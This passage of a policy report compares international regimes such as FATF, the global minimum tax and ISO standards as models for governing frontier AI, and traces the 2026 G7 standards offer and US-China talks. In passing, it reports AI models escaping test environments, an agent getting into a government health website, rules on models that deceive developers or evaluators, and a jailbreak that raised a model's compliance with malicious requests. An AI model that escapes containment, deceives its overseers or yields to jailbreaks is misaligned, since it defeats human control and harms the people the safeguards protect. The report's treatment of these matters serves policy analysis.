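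Enforcement remains very uneven. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, judged in 2022 that only two of the 47 exporters it assessed, Switzerland and the United States, were actively enforcing their laws. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the 1977 law, arguing that it disadvantaged American companies, and enforcement resumed in June under narrower guidelines. The other parties could criticise the change but could not reverse it. Peer review helps with one part of the earlier condition for deterring cheating, the chance of detection, but does little to make the consequences of being caught more serious.

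China has not joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, but it made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011. It had already ratified a UN convention with a similar requirement. So China adopted the rule without OECD examiners reviewing its enforcement, and Transparency International put China in its lowest category for enforcement in 2022.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its secretariat is at the OECD in Paris, but it is a separate body with its own members. FATF (2026) describes a global network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, most of which take part through regional bodies.

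FATF has 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. Experts from other governments carry out a "mutual evaluation" of each country, grading its laws against the recommendations and separately judging how well its system works in practice. Under FATF's *High-Risk and Other Monitored Jurisdictions*, a country faces further review if it gets one of the two lowest grades on 20 or more recommendations. It can also face review for refusing to take part in a regional body, so it cannot avoid scrutiny by staying out.

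FATF can place countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Those on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June 2026, including Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. FATF removed four countries in October and added none, leaving 18. The "blacklist" contains only Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, and FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

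Grey-listing is not itself a sanction. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out that American banks' duties come from American law, and that a grey-listing doesn't require extra checks on every customer linked to the country. But foreign banks may examine transactions with a listed country more closely, making those transactions slower and more expensive, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the list in October 2024, and the country agreed to an action plan. It then strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information on who owns companies and increased prosecutions. FATF inspectors confirmed the reforms on site, and the country left the list after two years.

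*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. It also warns that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the rise does not show how much crime FATF prevented. Results look much worse in the least developed countries, where evaluators rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Training investigators takes much longer than passing a law, which a parliament can do in a few months.

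China, a FATF member since 2007, and the United States have both gone through mutual evaluations, and neither has ever been on the grey list. In 2016 evaluators criticised the United States for not collecting the names of companies' real owners. Congress passed a law to fix this, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, which is due to be published in December. How FATF handles company ownership in that evaluation will be a good test of whether it holds a powerful member to the standard it applied to Côte d'Ivoire.

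### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a 15% minimum tax for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a group makes profits of 100 in a country that charges it 5%. Ignoring exemptions, it pays 5 there and owes another 10 to reach the minimum. The low-tax country can collect the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can. If that country has not adopted the tax either, other countries where the group operates can share the 10.

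A low-tax country that refuses to take part therefore saves the group no money and just gives the revenue away. Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates, which had long attracted companies with low taxes, both introduced 15% taxes on large groups from 2025, as one would expect from this design.

Tax authorities check compliance using a standard return that shows what a multinational group paid in each country. By the end of March 2026, 29 jurisdictions had signed an agreement to exchange these returns, so that a group can file once instead of in every country, according to RegFollower (2026).

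The United States supported the OECD's global minimum tax deal in 2021, but Congress never enacted it. In January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the country. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped the idea after the other G7 members agreed in June to exempt US-based groups. The wider group of participating governments accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026.

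Under the arrangement, the low-tax country in the example can still collect the 10 from an American group. If it doesn't, no other country can use the minimum-tax rules to collect the money, although the United States applies minimum taxes of its own. The country therefore has less reason to raise its tax on American groups than on German or Japanese ones. The official justification is that the American system serves a similar purpose. That is partly true, but the threat of retaliation probably mattered more, and no small country could have got the same terms.

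The OECD lists China as a participant in its joint tax project with the G20, and China agreed to the minimum tax in 2021. Hong Kong passed a law to apply it in 2025, but mainland China had not done so by then.

### Conditions for success

| Regime | How easy is compliance to measure? | Who checks | Cost of staying out | Treatment of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Easy, because the test methods are detailed | National inspectors, whose work foreign experts evaluate | Repeated tests | Same as other members |
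| Anti-Bribery Convention | Easy for laws, hard for hidden bribes | Examiners from other parties | Criticism at most | Reviewed, but free to relax enforcement |
| FATF | Easy for laws, hard for results | Evaluators from other governments | Slower and costlier banking | Evaluated, never listed |
| Minimum tax | Fairly easy, because it is a sum of money | Tax authorities | Lost revenue | Exempt from two of the three ways to collect |
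| Frontier AI in 2026 | Hard | A few national institutes, with companies' consent | Almost none | Voluntary testing |

Foreign experts examine governments under both the Anti-Bribery Convention and FATF. The main difference is that a bad FATF evaluation can lead to a listing that worries banks, which probably explains why FATF often gets quicker results. The comparison is imperfect because the convention's parties are mostly rich countries, unlike most grey-listed countries. But the explanation is consistent with a study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), which Trager and colleagues cite. The study found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance did best.

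However, penalties are not essential. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system has attracted seven non-members without threatening any, because passing the evaluation makes a country's laboratories more useful to foreign customers. The system depends heavily on measurable rules and trained inspectors, because a government is unlikely to accept a foreign test without knowing how the laboratory did it.

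These regimes are weakest on the condition that powerful states accept the same treatment as others. They can survive some special treatment, since both FATF and the minimum tax have kept most of their participants. Exemptions would do more damage to an AI regime, because the two countries most likely to demand them also develop most of the frontier models.

China takes part in FATF and the tax project, where it is one of the governments making the decisions, and stays outside the two regimes that began as OECD texts. It may care who writes the rules, but exclusion from FATF or the tax deal would also have hurt China more than exclusion from the other two. Both explanations fit its choices equally well, and four cases are too few to separate them.

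### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would copy parts of FATF and of the aviation and shipping regimes. Governments would create it to set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries that met them. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The organization would not certify individual companies or models.

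Certified countries would restrict trade with the rest through conditional market access, in which a government lets foreign products in only if the country they come from meets a standard. The rule would cover the whole supply chain. If a company in a certified country built a hospital scanner using a model trained in an uncertified country, other certified countries would refuse the scanner. Certified countries could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified ones. Belfield proposes a version based only on chips, in which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

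Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds the country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards. China similarly recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the agency's minimum standards. So China has no objection in principle to making access depend on an international safety standard, at least where it has a seat in the body that sets it.

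(Trager and colleagues note that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must explain much of that, so the figures say little about the effect of certification.)

Two features of the plan address earlier objections. National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, so an American laboratory would not have to show its training methods to an inspector from Beijing. A government could also ask the new organisation to do this monitoring on its behalf, which might prevent the gap between law and practice that FATF found in the poorest countries.

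Enforcement would also be more automatic than usual. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to another. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries whose laws already contain the trade restrictions. A country that wanted to spare an ally would then have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge one weakness, which is that if a few large markets left, many others could follow.

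*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start it and that their trade policies would then draw in others. But the United States would probably not qualify. The sample standards require governments to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres, and Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims licensing. The founders would have to loosen the standards, exempt the United States as the tax deal did, or begin without the country that has most of the leading computing power.

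### Whether exclusion would move a large rival

Suppose meeting the standard would cost a country's AI companies 20% of their annual sales. If certified countries account for 60% of those sales, staying out costs more than complying, so the country joins. If they account for only 10%, losing those sales is cheaper. China is closer to the second case than most countries because its companies have an enormous home market.

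A large rival can also retaliate. During its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers of cars, electronics and weapons need. Some certified governments might decide that a safety rule is not worth losing those supplies. FATF's blacklist gives little reason to think that isolating China would make it comply, since years of financial isolation have not made Iran or North Korea do so, and both are far smaller.

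Access to chips seems to offer the most leverage. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that governments can withhold computing power more easily than data or algorithms. But the United States already withholds many advanced chips from China for other reasons, so it cannot use the threat of withholding them to win compliance. It could instead offer to relax the controls in return for certification. That offer would be worth less to China now than a few years ago, since China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can already buy.

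An import ban would also be much harder to enforce on software than on aircraft. Airport officials know which country's airline has landed, but customs officers cannot tell whether engineers designed a car's brakes with a model from an uncertified country. Anyone can also download a Chinese open model without going through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that export-control systems would have to develop further to handle software.

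China could also bring a legal complaint. Trade law allows governments to restrict imports for safety or security, provided the restriction is not disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues argue that the import restrictions they propose would qualify, but China would almost certainly disagree. The World Trade Organization has no working appeals body, so the losing side could leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

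### What a certificate would measure

Two laboratories that run the same OECD chemical test should get similar results. No test for dangerous AI capabilities is that dependable, partly because developers keep changing the systems being tested. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that reliable standards may be hard to set if AI keeps progressing at its present rate, and that governments may have little incentive to adopt them without a consensus on the risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds that AI's risks spread more widely and are less clearly bounded than those of older technologies, so governments cannot simply copy existing institutions.

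Numerical thresholds like the one in the sample standards can quickly become outdated. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested that licensing might begin at 10²⁴ operations of total training compute. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 had already taken 20 times that amount, and by 2024 governments were settling on a threshold 100 times the 2023 suggestion. Trager and colleagues expected the figure to need adjusting, but each adjustment would reopen the argument over which countries' companies it covered.

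Inspectors could already check simpler things, such as whether a country has an AI regulator, whether the regulator can enter a data centre, and whether companies must report serious incidents. These questions have fairly clear answers and reveal few secrets. But FATF's record suggests that governments would score well for having such powers long before they used them effectively. A certificate based on these questions would usefully show that a country could supervise its developers, but not that their models were safe.

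### The risk of strengthening a competing bloc

Exclusion is less painful for a country that has somewhere else to go. WAICO, for example, could in principle issue certificates of its own.

Suppose the country that sells 60 of its 100 to certified countries sells the other 40 to a rival bloc with a looser standard that costs only 5 to meet. If it has to choose one bloc, the certified group is worth 60 − 20 = 40 and the rival is worth 40 − 5 = 35, so it chooses the certified group. If a few certified countries that buy 10 of the 60 then join the rival bloc, the certified group is worth 50 − 20 = 30 and the rival 50 − 5 = 45, so this country switches too. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a few departures could lead to more.

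The calculation assumes that governments would have to choose, and many would try to avoid choosing. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, would presumably want both certificates. Trager and colleagues also think a small initial group could make a broad agreement easier, because other countries would know the group could go ahead without them. They would give less advanced countries a voice on the governing board and reserve more influence for countries with leading AI industries, including any that caught up later. China would qualify for that greater influence from the start.

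Trade bans would probably work best on small countries that depend on foreign markets, but those countries train few frontier models. For China, MAD's method looks more promising than FATF's. A group of countries could agree to accept AI test results from any government whose inspectors passed an evaluation, without imposing trade bans on those that stayed out. Chinese developers would then benefit from their government's participation, and Beijing would find it harder to call the arrangement containment.

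## Harmonising AI safety rules and technical standards across borders

Governments can accept one another's AI test results only if the tests measure roughly the same thing, and they often don't. California and New York have almost the same rules for frontier models, and the EU asks for more on similar dangers. China's binding rules mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public, although its voluntary guidance covers several of the dangers that worry Western regulators.

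### What each arrangement demands

| Arrangement | What a government has to do | What it gives up | What it has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | Enact the shared text, and change it only when the others do | Its own wording and timing | Others will apply the text as strictly |
| Interoperability | Match its definitions and forms to those of other countries | Some freedom over format | Very little, because it still makes its own decision |
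| Mutual recognition | Accept a foreign certificate | The final say on whether a product is safe | Foreign inspectors are competent and honest |

Suppose a developer spends 100 working days on paperwork in each of four jurisdictions, for a total of 400. If all four had identical rules and accepted a single file, it would spend 100. If the rules differed but 60 of the 100 days produced material that all four accepted, it would spend 60 + 4 × 40 = 220. In this example, the second arrangement, interoperability, would save 180 days, compared with 300 under full harmonisation, and no government would have to trust another's inspectors. That makes interoperability the most realistic of the three approaches for the United States and China.

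Faveri and colleagues describe a dilemma for anyone writing a new rule. A rule that differs from existing ones may improve on them but makes the overall system more complicated, while copying an existing rule avoids that complexity but entrenches its flaws. Copying is riskier for frontier AI than for electrical plugs, because nobody yet knows which AI tests work.

### One frontier model in four places

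Take a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants to offer the model as a chatbot in the EU, California, New York and China. (The case is partly hypothetical, since the leading American laboratories have kept their chatbots out of mainland China.)

| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | China: binding rules |
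|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, applies from 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2023 |
| Risk assessment | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk | Much the same as California | Security assessment for services that can sway public opinion |
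| Testing | Adversarial tests; the code usually adds outside evaluators | No set test, but the developer must summarise its assessments | Much the same as California | Question banks on banned and harmful content |
| Incident reports | The code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | General cybersecurity rules, with deadlines of hours for serious incidents |
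| Disclosure | Files for the regulator and for firms that build on the model; public summary of training data | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | Much the same as California | Filing of the algorithm with the regulator; labels on AI-generated content |

The EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do. The EU's 16-month delay applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and does not change the duties on general-purpose models.

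The laws do not cover the same models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while the California and New York laws apply only above 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties but not under either American law. China's rules have no such threshold and also apply to small public chatbots.

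Reporting rules differ in which incidents they cover, as well as in how quickly reports are due. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

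The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so California's law would have required a report only if the break-in fell into the fourth group, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The EU code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. If that duty covers models still in testing, the same break-in could be reportable in the EU but not in California. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues warned that such differences could make it hard to assess incidents across jurisdictions. They also noted that New York and California have coordinated their definitions.

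### China's rules and its safety framework

Companies prepare for China's security assessment using a national standard that is formally voluntary. The standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, leaking trade secrets and inciting subversion. Assessors then sample at least 1,000 answers, and 90% of them must be acceptable.

These numbers make the Chinese test more precise than anything in the Californian law. But a chatbot could pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. That failure rate may be tolerable for biased or rude text, but even one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon would be unacceptable.

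China deals with the more extreme dangers mainly in its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version appeared in September 2024. The second, a year later, gave more attention to the misuse of AI for weapons and to systems that escape human control. Version 3.0 also covers models that deceive their evaluators. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised also saw risk categories from the international AI safety reports appearing in Chinese law. They disagreed about whether Beijing would act on catastrophic risk before it saw evidence of human-level AI.

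The developer in the example could reuse much of its work in the three Western jurisdictions, but not much of it in China.

| Document | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, with more detail | Yes | Yes, with small changes | Only to show that it follows the voluntary framework |
| Tests for weapons and cyberattack skills | Yes | In summary | In summary | Not required, and perhaps too sensitive to send |
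| Public report on a new model | In part | Yes | Yes | In part, for the filing |
| Facts about an incident | Yes | Yes, if it qualifies | Yes, if it qualifies | Yes, if it qualifies |
| Tests for banned content | Hardly | No | No | Yes |

A company could write one framework to EU standards and publish a version of it in California and New York, achieving interoperability without any agreement between governments. California's law goes a little further towards recognition. State officials may let a developer meet an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own, but the law has no such provision for foreign rules.

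### How ISO and IEC make AI standards

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017. The American national standards body runs its secretariat. A national body proposes a standard, experts from interested countries draft it, and members comment on successive versions. The process often takes about three years.

Each participating country has one vote. A draft passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote and none abstains, the draft needs 30 votes in favour, because more than 10 against would defeat it. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard alone.

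China has been an active member of the committee. It hosted the first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and a Chinese expert has led the working group on computational methods. Its complaint about exclusion has little force here, because it helps draft the texts and votes on the same terms as the United States. Influence in such committees depends heavily on who sends experts and writes drafts, which favours large countries and companies.

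The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to handle AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation has such a system and follows it. The standard does not set a pass mark for models or list dangerous capabilities to test for, so two certified companies could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

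Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. In September 2026 it was among four companies that confirmed their models had escaped test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Customers therefore could not treat the certificate as proof that the models were contained. However, the escapes do not show that Anthropic broke the standard, which would expect the company to record the failure, find the cause and improve its procedures.

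### Why the European standards are late

European standards have more legal effect than ISO's. Once the Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the AI Act. A company can comply in another way, but it must then show for itself that it meets the requirements.

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the AI standards by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed that deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies allowed the committee to skip a final vote on some drafts. Tanner and colleagues list the approval of the committee's first standard among the "wins" of summer 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

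The delay is partly because the committee could not simply adopt ISO's work. ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks as an organisation defines them, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have long written standards for the strength of a cable, but have far less experience in specifying when a hiring system is fair enough. The committee also has to win agreement from national bodies across Europe, and it relies on experts whose employers pay for their time.

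The delay weakened the case for applying the high-risk rules on schedule, since companies would have had to comply without the standards that explain them. The standards do little for frontier models because they mostly support the high-risk rules. The code of practice provides guidance for general-purpose models instead.

### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes tries to make test results comparable before anyone writes them into a standard. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in 2024. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

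| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned about testing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in set-up can change the scores |
| Early 2025 | Two open models, on harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and automatic graders did not always agree with people |
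| July 2025 | AI agents, on data leaks, fraud and cyberattack tasks | Settings affect results, and a final score can hide what the agent did on the way |

The institutes designed these exercises to compare testing methods, which still need work, and the results don't show which company's models are safest. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 5% success rate, while an institute that allows ten will find at least one success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Both figures would be correct, but if both institutes' countries banned models that score above 20%, the model would be legal in the first country and banned in the second.

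China is not a member. In February 2025 it presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several Chinese research institutions. The methods would allow the association to run the same tests, but the existing members would first have to invite it or publish enough detail for it to replicate the tests.

An American test of Chinese models shows why Beijing might be wary. In September 2025 CAISI, the US testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. These results are useful safety evidence, but CAISI also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the US commerce secretary presented the findings as proof of American superiority. A Chinese official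 could easily conclude that the tests served to promote American models, even if the security results were sound.

### The standards offer at Évian

The heads of the leading Western laboratories asked the G7 for common standards at a working lunch in Évian on 17 June 2026. About a dozen technology executives attended, along with President Trump and the other G7 leaders. Most of what is known about the lunch comes from OpenAI and from unnamed people who spoke to CNBC.

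Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, the dangers of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a chip trade that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give governments a place to work together.

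The offer included an incentive for other countries. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This carried some weight because the allies present had just seen that Washington could cut off their access within days. On 12 June the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had switched both off worldwide.

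The companies also had their own reasons, since a single standard would spare them a different test in every country and a forum with agreed procedures might make another sudden ban less likely.

The leaders were friendly but made no commitments. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said America was ahead of China. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for stronger international regulation at the close of the summit, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, spoke of a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies" (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*).

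None of the nine declarations the leaders adopted created a standards body, and Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The closest they came to a shared standard was a promise to move towards a harmonised, interoperable framework for protecting children online. Bitter (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that digital matters made up a smaller share of the commitments than in 2025, when they accounted for 47%. This is weak evidence of lost interest, since the share fell largely because the G7 made many commitments on other subjects.

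### Wheeler's case for making the standard enforceable

In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, urges the G7 to accept the offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. He argues that under voluntary compliance the outcome is "only a suggestion".

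Wheeler distinguishes technical standards, which make products work together, from behavioural standards, which govern how companies act. He expects the companies to prefer the technical kind, because it solves their problem of divergent rules and lets governments look busy. His own list of behavioural standards includes access to computing power for other developers, connections for outside applications, and audits of company conduct. Most of these items concern competition. A standard that met all of them could still leave a developer free to release a model that helps people build weapons, so Wheeler's argument for enforcement is more useful here than his agenda. (Google and Meta give money to Brookings, though his demands would hardly please either.)

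The proposed models are FATF, the money-laundering body, and the Basel Committee, which sets capital standards for banks. Neither can fine a bank, so both depend on others for enforcement. National regulators write the Basel standards into domestic rules and enforce them, while FATF relies on governments and banks to react to its lists. An equivalent body for AI would also need national regulators to enforce its standards, and the United States has no such regulator for frontier models.

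According to Lehane, Carney compared the proposed forum to a third financial body, the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 crisis. China, the main country that the Évian offer left out, belongs to all the financial bodies that Carney and Wheeler cite, including the Basel Committee and FATF. A banking standard that ignored China's enormous banks would be much less useful.

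Enforcement also has drawbacks at this stage. If regulators must block every model that fails a test, a bad test does more harm than it would if its results were only advisory, and governments have more reason to refuse the standard. Wheeler is probably right about the end point, but it is less clear that the G7 should have insisted on penalties before it had tests that two institutes could run and get the same result.

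### What became of the offer

| Proposal | Who would run it | Power over an unsafe model | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum, June 2026 | Governments, with the United States in the lead | None stated | Unclear, since Lehane spoke only of democracies |
| Amodei's agency, June 2026 | The US government | Could block it by law | Not spelled out |
| Hassabis's body, July 2026 | A body funded by the laboratories under US oversight | None at first, later a ban from the US market | Covered |
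| Industry body, September 2026 | The laboratories, without government oversight | None known | Not settled |

Hassabis published the most detailed version in July. He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Laboratories would share frontier models with the new body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. A model would eventually have to pass the tests before its developer could sell it in the United States, which would go some way towards Wheeler's second condition, but only once the tests had proved reliable.

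The plan covers models from any country, whether open or closed. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the plan gives foreign companies only one reason to take part, which is access to the American market. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights and earns little in the United States could ignore the plan. China responded to the G7 meeting by calling for a global AI organisation open to every country.

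The White House had drafted an order for a public-private body, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

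Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their AI safety group, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself. They did not expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round, and some people in the industry feared that the group would keep competitors out. There is no reliable sign that it had launched by early December 2026.

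Even this voluntary version may conflict with competition law. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that laboratories could coordinate on safety, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, Fladgate reports. His worry is reasonable, since the companies that define a frontier model would also decide which rivals have to pay for tests. A government seat on the board would reduce that danger, but the government has so far declined to take one.

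### Where rules are converging

Governments outside the G7 are converging on a similar list of duties for AI developers. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The announcement came with a review of how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that there is no draft law yet, and no threshold for which models it would cover.

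Later in 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway joined ten companies in a "Paris call" for AI safety and security. The signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed, while Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not. The shutdown commitments are more specific than most summit texts, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce them.

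AI safety rules are converging mostly in the kinds of measures they ask for. California, the EU and Australia may all ask for a framework, a test and an incident report, but disagree about what a good one contains. Asking for the same measures is enough for interoperability, because it lets a company reuse its files, but mutual recognition requires agreement on what those measures should contain.

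### What stands in the way

AI rules in the EU, the US and China have different aims. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) describes the EU's approach as based on rights, the American one as driven by the market and the Chinese one as centred on the state. The dissertation relies partly on counting how often official documents mention certain subjects, and its sources end in 2024, before Trump revoked the main American text. The contrast is still visible in the tests. A chatbot that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen killings accurately would do well on a European test of truthfulness but could fail a Chinese content test, and no technical committee can write a question about the killings that satisfies both.

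This does not rule out a common standard for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where all three governments want roughly the same result. The practical step would be to separate tests for these risks from political tests. China could keep its content rules and the EU its rights rules, and each would attach the same security annex. CAISI's report on DeepSeek combined the two kinds of test, covering jailbreaks and Chinese Communist Party narratives in one document.

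Immature measurement methods are a harder problem to solve, because governments cannot create a reliable test just by agreeing with each other. ISO usually takes three years to develop a standard. At the pace the UN panel estimated, the length of tasks that agents can handle would double at least five times in that period, so a detailed standard could be out of date before ISO published it.

US reluctance to regulate limits what other countries can align with. The accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in September 2026 commits the companies to internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise. But each company picks its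 own auditor, who checks the controls rather than the model. A European regulator would learn roughly as much from the audit as from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which also covers how a company manages AI.

The administration has been more willing to intervene than to write general rules, as Anthropic found in June. This makes harmonisation harder than if it had simply refused to act. Foreign governments can match their forms to a published American test, but not to Commerce Department decisions made one model at a time. In July, several members of Pax Silica were asking for reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. A published standard with known pass marks would reassure them more than a declaration of partnership.

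## What the United States and China have agreed on AI safety directly

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American side says this agreement now extends to other major military action. But the two governments do not appear to have published a joint document that defines any duties, and the warning channel was not yet working in mid-November.

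These steps could lead to a minimum agreement, in which rivals accept a few specific duties without sharing a regulator or joining a wider accord. The United States and the Soviet Union made one in 1988, when each promised to tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launch at least 24 hours in advance. The agreement did not limit how many missiles either side could test. It was clear what would violate it, and each side's satellites could usually detect an unannounced launch.

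### The talks since 2024

| Meeting | What both governments reported | What only one side reported | In operation by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A discussion of AI risks | Complaints about the other side | Lapsed in 2025 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant | A statement only |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Interest in working together on AI risks | US: a protocol to keep models from terrorists and criminals | No protocol known |
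| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | US: agreement to say "super intelligence" | Channel not working in mid-November |
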